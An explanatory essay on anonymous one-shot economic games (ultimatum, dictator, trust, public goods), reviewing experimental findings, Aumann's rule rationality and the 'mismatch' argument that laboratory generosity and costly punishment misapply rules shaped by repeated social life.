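# Laboratory games as unusual inputs to rules shaped by everyday social life

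## Anonymous one-shot games and what people do in them

Experimental economists study sharing, trust and punishment by having volunteers play short games for real money. In many of these experiments, two strangers play once, anonymously. Since the early 1980s, experimenters have found that many players give money away, repay strangers who trusted them, and spend money to punish unfair treatment. Standard economic theory assumes that players want as much money as they can get, and it predicts that in a single anonymous game they will share nothing and never pay to punish anyone.

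Economists, biologists and psychologists disagree about why people behave as they do in anonymous one-shot games. One proposal, the mismatch argument, is that people bring to the laboratory rules that serve them well in ordinary life, where they meet the same people again and others see what they do. A rule here tells a person what to do in each kind of situation, and the person follows it without working out each case afresh. Unlike ordinary life, these games are one-shot, meaning that the same players play once and have no later dealings with each other, and anonymous, meaning that players never learn each other's identity, so no reputation can form.

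### Five games and what self-interest recommends

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version that Fehr and Henrich (2003) use in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, a player earns 7 by defecting and 5 by cooperating if the other cooperates, and 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if the other defects. If players care only about their own earnings, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

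The public goods game extends this conflict to a group. Each member receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter then increases the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. Suppose four players have $20 each and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6. Each dollar contributed becomes $1.60, of which the contributor gets back 40 cents, losing 60 cents. Each player ends with $32 if everyone contributes everything and $20 if nobody contributes. A lone free-rider among three full contributors ends with $44 while the others get $24, so a self-interested player would contribute nothing.

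In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, such as $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Theorists solve the game by backward induction, working out the best choice at the last step and then at the step before it. A responder who wants money will take one cent rather than nothing, and a proposer who foresees this will offer one cent and keep $9.99.

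Nash equilibrium alone gives a much less definite prediction. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, point out that every division of the money can be an equilibrium. If the responder plans to refuse anything under $4 and the proposer offers exactly $4, the proposer would lose by offering less or more, and the responder cannot gain by changing the plan. Backward induction excludes this outcome because the plan contains a threat that a money-maximizing responder would not carry out. Once an offer of $3 has arrived, refusing it costs $3 and gains nothing. For this reason, Güth and Kocher find equal offers less troublesome for game theory than the refusal of low ones.

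The dictator game removes the responder's veto from the ultimatum game. One player, the dictator, divides a sum between themselves and a recipient who has no move. Giving away $2 of $10 leaves the dictator with $8 instead of $10, so a self-interested dictator would give nothing. Researchers often compare the two games to separate generosity from fear of refusal.

The trust game comes from a 1995 experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe, which EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes. A sender and a receiver start with $10 each, and the sender may pass any part of this to the receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver then decides how much to return. If the sender passes $5, the receiver gets $15 and holds $25. If the receiver then returns $7.50, the sender ends with $12.50 and the receiver with $17.50, so both gain. But a self-interested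 receiver returns nothing, and a self-interested sender who foresees this sends nothing.

### How experimenters secure anonymity and single play

All of these predictions apply only if the game stands alone. If the players will meet again, or if other people will hear what they did, even a selfish person may have good reason to share. In the experiments that Fehr and Henrich review, subjects therefore never learn who their partners are. Anonymous play also gives researchers a baseline for measuring how people behave differently when their identities are known.

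The arrangements can be simple. In an ultimatum experiment in Indonesia, Cameron (1999, *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*) seated proposers on one side of the room and responders on the other, gave all instructions in writing, and ran the games in almost complete silence. The instructions stated that the game was anonymous and that nobody would play the same person twice. Each subject played two rounds with different partners, a common arrangement, so "one-shot" refers to each pairing rather than a subject's whole session.

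Players may still care what the experimenter thinks of them. Some researchers therefore use double-blind procedures and tell subjects that the experimenter will see only the overall results and cannot link choices to individuals. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe ran their trust game this way. In dictator games, double-blind procedures cut giving by about half. Trust games seem less sensitive. Johnson and Mislin's *Trust Games* (2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found no significant effect of the double-blind protocol.

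### Offers and refusals

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. In earlier bargaining experiments, subjects had usually sat face to face and talked freely, so physical attraction or prior acquaintance could affect the outcome, which Güth wanted to avoid. Twenty-one pairs of subjects divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Seven proposers offered half and the average offer was 37 percent, according to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Two responders refused. When the subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to about 32 percent and refusals rose to five by Falk's count, or six by Vanderschraaf's (2025) in *“Anything Goes” in an Ultimatum Game?* The proposer who came closest to the textbook prediction offered one pfennig out of five marks, and the responder refused it.

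Hundreds of ultimatum experiments have followed. Güth and Kocher report that offers in the standard game average around 40 to 50 percent and that responders almost always accept offers of this size. Vanderschraaf gives a refusal rate of about one half for offers under 20 percent, whereas Güth and Kocher say acceptance falls quite quickly toward zero below that level. These estimates probably differ in part because proposers seldom make very low offers. In some societies, mostly those with less market trade, offers are much lower and responders hardly ever refuse.

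A proposer may make a large offer out of self-interest rather than generosity. If responders refuse half of all $2 offers from a $10 sum, a proposer who offers $2 can expect 0.5 × $8 = $4, while one who offers $4 can expect close to $6. A proposer who cares only about money and knows how responders behave will therefore offer about 40 percent.

Refusals are harder to reconcile with self-interest, because the responder moves last and only chooses between some money and none. Güth and Kocher argue that noise, mistakes or confusion cannot explain them. People may well make more mistakes when mistakes cost them less money, which could explain why they refuse low offers more often than high ones, but not why they refuse substantial unfair offers so often.

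Responders also consider what refusing can achieve. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) describe a variant in which several responders compete for a single offer that any of them can accept. Proposers then offer much less, and responders refuse far less often. A responder who expects a rival to accept cannot punish the proposer by refusing.

### When the stakes are months of income

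Refusing a $2 offer costs little, and people might behave differently if more money were at stake. Cameron tested this with students in Yogyakarta in 1994. One group of 37 pairs played first for 5,000 rupiah, about $2.50, and then for 200,000 rupiah, about three times what the average participant spent in a month. Offers averaged 38 percent at the low stake and 42 percent at the high one, a difference that was not statistically significant, and acceptances rose from 79 to 90 percent. For a given percentage offer, responders were more willing to accept when the stakes were higher. But only three of the 37 proposers offered less than 20 percent in the high-stakes round, so the experiment provided little evidence on how people respond to a small share of a large sum.

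In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran ultimatum games in Indian villages. They varied the stakes by a factor of 1,000 and designed the games to nudge proposers towards unfair offers. According to an outline of the study, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders refused more than a quarter of offers when about a month's income was at stake, and one in 24 when about a year's income was.

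These responders gave up only the offer, not the whole sum, so a person who refused a fifth of a month's income lost about six days' earnings. That is still a lot of money to spend on punishing a stranger. People therefore refuse even substantial sums, but they do so less often as refusing costs more, and almost never when the cost is high enough.

### Giving, repaying and strong reciprocity

In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, people typically give around 20 percent of the money on average, according to Fehr and Charness. Roughly a third give nothing. Ultimatum offers average about twice as much as dictators give, so a good part of the usual ultimatum offer is probably meant to avoid refusal.

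In the trust game of Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 30 of the 32 senders passed some money. The average was $5.16, and five sent the full $10. Of the 28 receivers whose partner had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing. EconPort counts another twelve who returned more than their partner had sent, while *Reciprocal Motives* counts eleven. On average, senders got back about 50 cents less than they had passed. The researchers then ran the game with new subjects, who first read a summary of what the original 32 pairs had done. Although the summary showed how often receivers had kept the money, the new senders still passed $5.36 on average, and they got back $6.46. Sending money doesn't necessarily show trust, however, since a sender may simply want the other person to have more.

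Behaviour in public goods games also varies from person to person. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications of an experiment that measures how much a subject contributes depending on what others contribute, with more than 7,000 subjects. The most common pattern was conditional cooperation, which means giving more when others give more. Free-riding was frequent, and very few people gave regardless of what others did. Contributions decline when groups play several rounds.

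Economists use the term strong reciprocity for the willingness to reward fair behaviour and punish unfair behaviour at a net cost, with no future gain expected. Fehr and Henrich distinguish it from reciprocal altruism, which is helping in order to receive help later, and from indirect reciprocity, which is helping in order to gain a good reputation. They illustrate the difference with a prisoner's dilemma in which player B sees player A's choice before moving. If A has cooperated, B gets 7 by defecting or 5 by cooperating. In an anonymous one-shot game, a strong reciprocator takes the 5 to reward A's cooperation. A reciprocal altruist takes the 7 because A will never return the favour, and a person concerned with reputation does the same because nobody will hear of the choice.

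In experiments of this kind that allow intermediate levels of cooperation, between 40 and 60 percent of B players typically respond as strong reciprocators, giving more the more A gave. Often another 40 to 60 percent give nothing, regardless of what A does. In one extension, A could spend money at the end of the game to raise or lower B's earnings by $2.50 for every dollar spent. Many A players rewarded high cooperation and punished low cooperation, even though they had nothing to gain by then. B players expected this and cooperated much more than they did when A had no such option. Fehr and Charness also describe experiments in which onlookers pay to reduce the earnings of a dictator who treated someone else unfairly.

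Most of the classic experiments used university students, who are more selfish as a group than the general population. Fehr and Charness collect studies that sort people into types by having them choose repeatedly between an equal split and various unequal ones. Between 29 and 58 percent of students count as selfish on this test, compared with 5 to 20 percent in broad population samples. Choosing between two splits differs from repaying a favour, so these figures do not translate directly into rates of repayment, but they suggest that student experiments understate how common unselfish behaviour is.

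Researchers have offered three kinds of explanation for these results. Players may understand the game and care about fairness or other people's earnings. They may misunderstand the game and not see that giving or refusing costs them money and brings nothing back. Or they may be applying a rule made for other situations, in which people meet the same partners again and hear how others have behaved. The game theorist Robert Aumann interprets refusals in the ultimatum game this way.

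## Choosing a rule instead of an act

Aumann thinks that a responder who refuses $20 in the ultimatum game understands the game but is following a rule that works well in ordinary bargaining. In his view, the experimenter has arranged one of the rare situations in which that rule fails. Aumann, a 2005 Nobel laureate in economics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has defended this view for three decades.

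### Act rationality and rule rationality

In the lecture slides *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, Aumann defines act rationality as choosing the best act in each situation on its own. A rule-rational person instead follows, for each kind of situation, the rule that does best on the whole, even though it sometimes leads to a poor act. Aumann describes act rationality as conscious and deliberate, and rule rationality as subconscious and either evolved or learned. People end up with good rules because bad ones die out or fall into disuse. Moral philosophers make a similar distinction between act utilitarians, who judge each act by its consequences, and rule utilitarians, who ask whether the act follows a rule that has good consequences.

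Aumann contrasted rule-rationality with act-rationality in *Rationality and Bounded Rationality* (1995) and later devoted a discussion paper to the distinction, *Rule-rationality versus act-rationality* (2008). He came to see it as a bridge between mainstream and behavioural economics. Mainstream economists assume that people pursue their interests as well as they can, while behavioural economists find that people follow rules of thumb, often with poor results. In *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, he argues that people do follow rules, which usually serve them well but can fail in exceptional or "contrived" situations.

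Aumann argues that behavioural rules evolved, as bodies did, and that "evolution works on the usual, the common". A tendency that gains a person $1 in each of a thousand ordinary dealings and loses $100 in a single unusual one leaves that person $900 ahead, so it can spread. Aumann (2025) makes the same case in *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour*, a lecture in Lindau, Germany. For an earlier lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he specified that he means both biological and cultural evolution.

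Aumann often introduces the idea with the 2002 Nobel prize, which Daniel Kahneman and Vernon Smith shared. Kahneman had found that people rely on rules of thumb that sometimes lead to severe errors, while Smith had found that prices in experimental markets come very close to those that theory predicts. Aumann explains this by saying that Smith studied the usual case and Kahneman the unusual one. But Smith's markets were set up in a laboratory too, so a laboratory setting alone doesn't make a situation "contrived". The situation must lack something that the rule depends on and that ordinary situations have, such as the prospect of meeting again.

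Rules of thumb also fail outside the laboratory. Skuse (2022), in *Economics Embracing our Warts and All Selves*, quotes Aumann as telling a meeting that such rules "are almost always beneficial because they evolved". At the same meeting another laureate, Daniel McFadden, presented research on Medicare Part D, an American programme that lets older people choose each year among about 50 drug insurance plans. About 90 percent keep the plan they have, even if their medical needs and the plan's costs change substantially, and McFadden's team found that inattention raises drug costs by about 20 percent. The decision is an ordinary one and involves a lot of money, but it comes up only once a year, and nothing like it existed for most of human history. Aumann's argument therefore depends mainly on how common a situation was while the rule was developing, and some situations in daily life are rare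 too.

### When the best rule recommends a poor act

A short formula makes the idea exact. Write f(s) for the frequency of situation s, r(s) for the act that rule r recommends there, and u(r(s), s) for what that act earns. The rule-rational choice from a set R of available rules is the rule that maximizes

V(r) = Σ f(s) × u(r(s), s),

where the sum runs over all situations s. The frequencies f(s) describe the shaping distribution, which is the mix of situations in which people acquired the rule.

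If R contains every possible rule, so that a rule can pair any situation with any act, then the best rule is also act-rational wherever f(s) is above zero. Suppose the best rule assigned, to a situation with frequency 0.05, an act that earns $20 less than the best act there. A rule that assigned the best act there and matched the original everywhere else would earn 0.05 × $20 = $1 more on average, so the original could not be the best rule. The same argument works for any frequency above zero and any shortfall.

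The best available rule can therefore recommend a poor act only if the situation's frequency, f(s), was zero or the set of available rules, R, does not include a better rule. People may also follow rules that are worse than the best available one, because selection and learning take time, and they take longest for rare situations.

In *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, the economist Larry Samuelson (2004) gives an example of a situation that never occurred while the rule was evolving. Suppose female birds prefer males with long tails because long tails indicate other qualities of a good mate, and an experimenter glues plastic feathers to the tails of some males. If the females flock to these males, a biologist will take this as support for the theory. The females' ancestors never met a plastic tail, so a rule that failed to distinguish plastic from real feathers did them no harm.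 An economist might instead count the result against the theory, since a plastic tail indicates nothing about the male and a rational bird would ignore it.

The set R may be limited because people cannot perceive the difference between two situations, or because checking takes time and effort. In a bargaining example with invented numbers, a responder receives an insulting offer of $20. In 95 percent of such dealings, the two people will meet again or others are watching. Refusing then earns the responder $60 later, because people make better offers to someone who won't be pushed around, so the responder ends up $40 better off than by accepting. In the other 5 percent, refusing earns nothing later, and the responder loses the $20.

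| Rule | Repeated or observed (95%) | Neither (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always reject | +$40 | −$20 | +$37 |
| Reject only when it pays | +$40 | $0 | +$38 |

If telling the cases apart were free, the responder would do best to reject only when doing so is profitable. But this earns only $1 more per offer than always rejecting, so always rejecting is better if telling the cases apart costs more than that.

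If p is the share of dealings that are neither repeated nor observed, always rejecting low offers earns an average of 40 − 60p dollars more than always accepting them, so it is the better rule when p is below two-thirds. But telling the cases apart would add 20p dollars per offer. If half of all dealings were one-shot and anonymous, it would be worth paying up to $10 per offer to recognize them, and a person who still refused every low offer would be following a poor rule.

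Telling the cases apart is also worth more when the stakes are higher. If every sum in the example were a hundred times larger, the selective rule would earn $100 more than the blunt one, and most people would find it worthwhile to stop and think. Consistent with this, Andersen and colleagues found that refusals in Indian villages became rare at the highest stakes. However, people who simply weigh fairness against money would also refuse less often as refusing became more expensive, so this evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

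Aumann (2017), in *Rule Rationality*, also uses a different standard, calling a rule optimal if no other rule does better in most situations. In the bargaining example, the selective rule yields a better result in only 5 percent of dealings, so "always reject" is optimal by this standard even if telling the cases apart is free. But the standard ignores how much is gained or lost in each situation. A rule that earned $1 more than its rival in 95 percent of dealings and $100 less in the rest would count as better, although it would earn about $4 less on average. The average is closer to what selection or learning would favour, since both gains and losses add up over many dealings. The formula takes other people's behaviour as given, whereas Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, study rules that an opponent may observe.

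### Bees, hunger and pride

People can follow a rule without being able to state it. Aumann distinguishes the rule from the mechanism that carries it out. His first example, the honey-gathering of bees, comes from unpublished work on bees and artificial flowers by Andreas Bertsch in about 1985. The best act for a bee is to look for food wherever it can be found. The bee's rule is to go by experience, and the mechanism is a learning window, a limited period in which an animal acquires a particular kind of knowledge. In a meadow, experience is a good guide to where the nectar is, but an experimenter can fill and empty artificial flowers at will. If the nectar moves after the learning window has closed, a bee that goes by experience will keep returning to empty flowers.

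A lone bee in an experiment tends to divide its visits between two nectar sources in proportion to their yields, although it would collect more by keeping to the richer one. When many bees compete for the same nectar, simple foraging habits of this kind spread them over the sources until no bee could do better elsewhere. People do something similar when they guess whether a light will flash red or green. If it flashes red 70 percent of the time, a person who guesses red 70 percent of the time is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of cases, while one who always guesses red is right in 70 percent. Aumann includes this habit, called probability matching, among his examples and connects it with choosing a route to work, presumably because the road that is usually faster would jam if every driver took it.

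In humans, the mechanism is often a feeling. Chu reports in *Homo economicus reconsidered* that Aumann stresses that people eat because they are hungry, not because they want the energy to live. For the ultimatum game, Aumann gives the rule as "Don't let people kick you in the stomach!" and the mechanisms as pride, self-respect, insult and revenge.

His slides list reputation among the irrelevant explanations of refusals, even though the theory is about rules that work well in repeated dealings. Reputation can explain why people who took offence easily did well in the past without being the reason a particular responder refuses today. In an anonymous game, the responder has no reputation to protect and refuses because the offer is insulting.

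If this is right, experimenters cannot remove the effect of ordinary life just by telling subjects that nobody will learn what they chose. Subjects may believe this and still feel insulted, just as a drink still tastes sweet to someone who knows it contains no sugar. A responder's anger would also be poor evidence for choosing between theories, since someone who simply dislikes unfairness would be angry too. Samuelson thinks the two explanations may well go together. He suggests that evolution may have compensated for people's imperfect reasoning by giving them preferences that we would not expect perfectly rational beings to have.

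### Pooling games that look alike

In *Analogies, adaptation, and anomalies*, Samuelson (2001) built a formal model in which people use a limited stock of analogies to think about the situations they meet. They apply whichever analogy seems to fit best, and they balance the gains from more sophisticated decisions against the demands on scarce reasoning resources. They develop a finely tuned analogy for an interaction if it is important enough, and different enough from others, that a generic one would serve them too poorly. In these interactions they look rational. In interactions that are rare, unimportant or similar to others, they may apply an unsuitable analogy, and an observer then sees an anomaly.

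Samuelson represents his decision makers as finite automata, simple machines with a limited number of internal states. More states allow finer distinctions between situations, but each one carries a penalty. Mengel (2008), in *Learning Across Games*, explains how this trade-off can lead an automaton to handle ultimatum games and other bargaining games in a single state. The automata compete in a tournament, which makes the penalty for an extra bargaining state high compared with the payoff it would add.

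Mengel's own model quantifies the effect of pooling. Her players learn from their payoffs both how to sort games into classes and how to act in each class. In one example, they face the ultimatum game and a second game in which a player who refuses an offer can make a counter-offer, but each delay shrinks the payoffs by a factor δ. If players tell the games apart and reason by backward induction, the proposer offers a share of δ/(1 + δ) in the game with counter-offers and practically nothing in the ultimatum game. If they treat the games as one, and the game with counter-offers makes up a fraction f of their bargaining, there is a stable outcome in which the proposer offers δf/(1 + δf) in both.

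When players pool the two games, the more common one largely determines what they offer in the rarer one. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that 95 percent of all bargaining allows counter-offers. Players who tell the games apart offer 47 percent when counter-offers are possible and nothing in the ultimatum game. Players who pool them offer 46 percent in both, which is within the range experimenters usually find in ultimatum games. If only 10 percent of bargaining allowed counter-offers, pooling players would offer about 8 percent in both.

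This outcome is stable even if telling the games apart costs very little. The proposer offers the 46 percent that the responder insists on, so the responder never loses money by refusing and has no reason to learn the difference. In real experiments, however, some proposers make low offers, and responders who refuse them lose money. These responders should learn to tell the games apart, so Mengel requires the reasoning cost to be more important than the noise in players' behaviour. Her model therefore explains generous offers better than it explains frequent, costly refusals. Other stable outcomes may exist. With the numbers above, pooling is sure to be the only one if telling the games apart costs a little more than half of the sum being divided, which is implausibly high.

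Some evidence suggests that people sort games into classes. LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd (2022), in *Feature-weighted categorized play across symmetric games*, simulated players who place each game in one of two groups and choose the same act throughout a group. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the players consider how much they would gain by defecting against a cooperator, how much they would save by defecting against a defector, and how much better mutual cooperation is than mutual defection. With experience, they come to weight these considerations differently. LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd compared the model with results from 26 versions of the prisoner's dilemma and 19 of the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too. It fitted the results much better than standard learning models did, although it has no parameters to adjust to them.

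Most of these experiments repeated a single game. There is less evidence on people who play a series of different games, although the model did better than its strongest rival there too. All the players gained the relevant experience in the laboratory. The results support the general idea that people sort games, but they don't show that anyone treats an anonymous ultimatum game like a dispute with a neighbour.

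### Could any behaviour count against the theory?

Aumann applies his idea to a wide range of cases, including the enjoyment of food and sex, the preference for immediate rewards, the extra value people put on things they already own, altruism, and bees and orchids. He also includes a famous problem about a woman named Linda, who is outspoken and concerned with social justice. Many people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

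Aumann discusses the Linda problem under the heading of relevance, together with an old riddle. A traveller going to St Ives meets a man with seven wives, each wife has seven sacks, and so on through cats and kits. The listener is asked how many were going to St Ives. Someone who adds everything up gets 2,802, but the answer is one. In ordinary conversation people usually mention details because they matter, so a listener who uses all of them will usually do well.

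This is plausible, but one could invent a rule for almost anything. If responders refuse low offers, one could say they are following a rule against letting others push them around, and if they had accepted, a rule to take whatever they can get. A theory that allows either rule doesn't explain why responders refuse rather than accept. Samuelson notes that critics have accused evolutionary psychologists of telling "just-so stories" of this kind, and he agrees that an evolutionary approach must do more.

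The formula shows the problem with freely adding exceptions to defend the theory. Responders refuse low offers far less often if a rival responder can accept the same offer. The rule "never accept an insult" does not predict this, so a defender might change it to "refuse an insult if refusing will hurt the person who made it". Each such change adds a rule to R. Once R contains every possible rule, the best one recommends the best act in every situation that occurs with any frequency, and the theory no longer explains why anyone refuses $20 in such a situation.

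Defenders can avoid this by setting the values in the formula before they look at the behaviour. They would need to estimate how common the situations are, what each act earns, and how hard it is to tell the situations apart. Samuelson's 2001 model then makes a testable prediction that anomalies should be rare in interactions that are frequent, important and easy to distinguish from others. If people kept making the same serious mistake in such interactions, that would count against the theory. In his 2004 essay, Samuelson asks theorists to identify in advance the observations that would make them reconsider.

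A study by Douglas Dyer and John Kagel, which Samuelson describes, comes close to this standard. Professional bidders for construction contracts bid too aggressively in laboratory auctions and suffered from the winner's curse, in which the winner tends to be the person with the most overoptimistic estimate. In real construction auctions, a winner can typically withdraw a bid without penalty if it contains an "arithmetic error", and in practice virtually any request to withdraw qualifies. The bidders had learned to bid with some protection against their own optimism, which the laboratory auctions lacked. Researchers could test this explanation by allowing withdrawals in the laboratory and seeing whether the same bids still lose money.

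Predicting which games people will treat as similar is harder. Mengel reports an experiment with Veronika Grimm in which participants played several games over 100 rounds, and the distance between the games' payoffs, a natural measure of similarity, explained none of their behaviour. Without a better measure, a theorist can always claim afterwards that subjects confused a game with whichever situation fits the results.

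Aumann's slides are more open to this criticism than the formal models. For most of his examples, he does not estimate how common the situations are or what people gain by following the rule in them. He also attributes the 2008 financial crisis to people responding rationally to bad incentives, but he does not explain when economists should look for a rule and when for an incentive.

### Is a rule rational because it evolved?

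One philosophical objection is that behaviour favoured by evolution need not be rational. On a common view, people act rationally if what they do makes sense given their aims and beliefs, whereas natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Aumann claims on one of his slides that evolution produces rationality even in a bee. A critic would reply that evolution produces well-adapted behaviour, and that a bee can be well adapted without having reasons for what it does. Similarly, the fact that taking offence helped someone's ancestors does not give that person a reason to refuse $20 today.

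If the critic is right, Aumann has accepted the behavioural economists' view that people follow rules of thumb which sometimes fail, and has suggested where the rules come from, but he has not reconciled the two schools of economics. The critic adds that evolutionary explanations cover only part of psychology and economics. On this reading, Aumann is advising behavioural economists to look for such explanations where they can, which is sensible but hardly a new paradigm. *We're all behavioral economists now* (2019) makes a related argument about attempts to build behavioural factors into standard theory, concluding that the proposed synthesis is distinctly behavioural and not neoclassical.

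Aumann's partial answer, according to Skuse, is that the two schools are consistent "if the rules of thumb actually do promote the goals of their users". This condition is plausible for rules that people learn during their lives, since people tend to repeat what got them what they wanted. Mengel's players learn this way. The condition is less plausible for inherited tendencies. For example, sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but many people who act on it use contraception, and this is not a mistake by their own standards.

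The mismatch argument requires that people's rules took shape mostly in repeated or observed interactions, and that people still apply them in anonymous one-shot games. Both claims could be true whether or not we call the rules rational, so the argument does not depend on settling this dispute.

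## The mismatch argument and how rare anonymous strangers are

Set out step by step, the mismatch argument has four premises:

1. People acquired their rules for sharing, trusting and punishing in a social life where they mostly dealt with people they would meet again, or acted where others could see them.
2. Natural selection, learning or both fitted the rules to those dealings.
3. Anonymous one-shot games contain cues that trigger the same rules.
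4. In these games, following the rules costs money and brings nothing back.

If the mismatch argument is right, kindness and punishment in these games are generalization errors, poor acts that result from applying a rule beyond the situations that shaped it. The games would then be no evidence that people have a taste for fairness, or that human cooperation evolved because it benefited groups.

Premise 4 holds by design, because experimenters set the payoffs and keep the players apart. Most of the dispute concerns premises 1 and 3.

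People may really dislike unfairness because this dislike was useful in repeated dealings, so the conclusion about taste goes further than the premises allow. The premises undermine only the inference from laboratory games to the claim that evolution favoured unselfishness towards people one will never meet again.

### The theory that the argument was meant to answer

Around 2000, a network of economists and anthropologists, including Ernst Fehr, Joseph Henrich, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Robert Boyd, argued that strong reciprocity is an adaptation, a trait that spread because of its benefits. But strong reciprocators bear losses that their selfish neighbours avoid, so within any one group they should leave fewer descendants. The network argued that group selection could offset this disadvantage, because groups with many strong reciprocators would survive wars, famines and other disasters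 more often.

In a model by Gintis that Fehr and Henrich describe, ordinary reciprocity also breaks down during such disasters, because people who may not survive the year have little reason to invest in a partner's future goodwill. However, migration mixes the genes of neighbouring groups, which weakens selection between them. Many supporters therefore prefer a cultural version, in which groups stay different because newcomers adopt local customs.

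Burnham and Johnson (2005), in *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation*, argue that strong reciprocity is not new, is maladaptive, and evolved by individual selection, whereas its supporters had called it a newly documented part of human nature, adaptive, and a product of group selection. They accept that group selection may in theory play a role, but consider it neither necessary nor sufficient to explain human cooperation. Hagen and Hammerstein (2006), in *Game theory and human evolution*, criticize the cultural version of the theory. They conclude that the experiments show the limits of two models of the mind that economists and evolutionary biologists commonly use without stating them.

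Price (2008) gives the fullest statement of the mismatch argument in *The Resurrection of Group Selection as a Theory of Human Cooperation*, a review of two books by members of the network. He defends the standard view in evolutionary psychology that the mind executes adaptations, each of which works like an "if, then" instruction. He objects to the idea that the mind works out the payoffs in a game and picks the largest. An adaptation will respond to the right kind of input even if something new about the setting makes the response useless or harmful. Toads, for example, snap at small things that move past them. If an experimenter rolls insect-sized metal pellets past a toad, it will keep eating them until it is full of metal. A herring gull will care for eggs an experimenter has put in its nest, even if they are the wrong colour.

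This does not imply that metal once nourished toads. Likewise, giving money away in an anonymous game does not imply that people's ancestors gave things away in anonymous encounters. Price also appeals to simplicity, following the biologist George Williams, who held that a trait should not be explained by selection between groups if selection between individuals is enough to explain it.

The toad example shows that a harmful act in a new setting may come from a rule that was useful in the old one, but whether laboratory generosity is such a case depends on premises 1 and 3. If the mismatch argument is correct, it removes the games from the evidence for group selection, but it doesn't prove that group selection never happened.

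The games do not fit group selection especially well either. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, point out that cultural group selection should lead people to help members of their own group, and perhaps to harm outsiders. An anonymous partner could be a member or an outsider, so the theory still has to explain why players treat this person as a member.

### Three different mistakes

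People who call laboratory kindness a mistake may mean three different things. The strictest claim is that the game is wholly new. On this view, the situations that shaped the rule included nothing like the game, just as the ancestors of Samuelson's female birds never met a plastic tail, so selection never penalized the behavior the rule produces there. This claim needs a very strong form of premise 1. It is false if people's ancestors regularly had unobserved, one-time dealings with strangers.

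A weaker claim is that people did meet such situations but grouped them with more common ones, as the bargainers in Mengel's model do. This requires only that one-shot, anonymous dealings were too rare or too unimportant to be worth recognizing. Recognizing them becomes more valuable as they become more common, as in the bargaining example with the $20 offer, so the claim depends heavily on how often they occurred.

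People may also recognize that an encounter is probably one-shot and still cooperate, because treating a lasting relationship as a single meeting would be a worse mistake than wasting a favour. Raihani and Bshary list this explanation separately from the mismatch argument, which they also call the "big mistake" hypothesis. In their account of the mismatch argument, people's strategies evolved among known partners, whereas in this explanation they evolved for dealing with strangers, when nobody could be sure whether they would meet again. This explanation could be true even if one-shot encounters were common.

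If a rule took shape under this kind of uncertainty, the generalization error occurs in the laboratory, where the experimenter guarantees that there will be no further meeting and people still act as though there might be one. Helping a stranger on the road and never seeing them again is not such an error, because encounters like this helped shape the rule, and its benefits outweighed the wasted favours.

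Evidence that people's ancestors often dealt with strangers would therefore refute the novelty claim and weaken the pooling claim, but it would not count against the explanation based on harmful mistakes.

### How likely a second meeting has to be

Fehr and Henrich argue that cooperation can be a poor choice even when the chance of a second meeting is well above zero. In their view, critics are therefore wrong to focus on whether any ancestral encounter was completely anonymous and certain never to be repeated, though perhaps none was.

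To show this, they use a two-player prisoner's dilemma that may repeat. Let c be what each player earns in a round if both cooperate, d what each earns if both defect, and t the extra amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. After each round, the players meet again with probability p, the continuation probability. Suppose both follow a trigger strategy, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting in every later round.

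The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − p), so two players who always cooperate can each expect c/(1 − p). A player who defects at once gets c + t in the first round and d in every later one, which comes to c + t + pd/(1 − p). Cooperating earns more if

p > t/(t + c − d).

The threshold continuation probability is therefore t/(t + c − d), where t is the gain from temptation and c − d is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In Fehr and Henrich's game with payoffs of 7, 5 and 2, t is 7 − 5 = 2 and c − d is 5 − 2 = 3, so the threshold is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. If the continuation probability is 0.5, a cooperator can expect 10 and a defector 9. If it is 0.3, a cooperator can expect about 7.1 and a defector about 7.9.

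Equivalently, the expected number of further meetings, p/(1 − p), must exceed t/(c − d). In the example, players do better by cooperating if they can expect more than two-thirds of a further meeting on average. This low threshold helps the mismatch argument, since even people who barely know each other may expect to meet once more.

But the threshold rises with the temptation. If defecting gained a player 20 instead of 2, the threshold would be 20/23, or about 0.87, and the players would need to expect almost seven further meetings. Fehr and Henrich think that when a person's survival is at stake, the temptation is practically infinite and the threshold is close to 1. They also chose assumptions that favour their opponents. A trigger strategy never forgives, and such a harsh penalty makes cooperation worthwhile at a lower continuation probability than a mild one would. Even above the threshold,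 cooperation isn't guaranteed, because two players who expect each other to defect will both defect, however often they meet.

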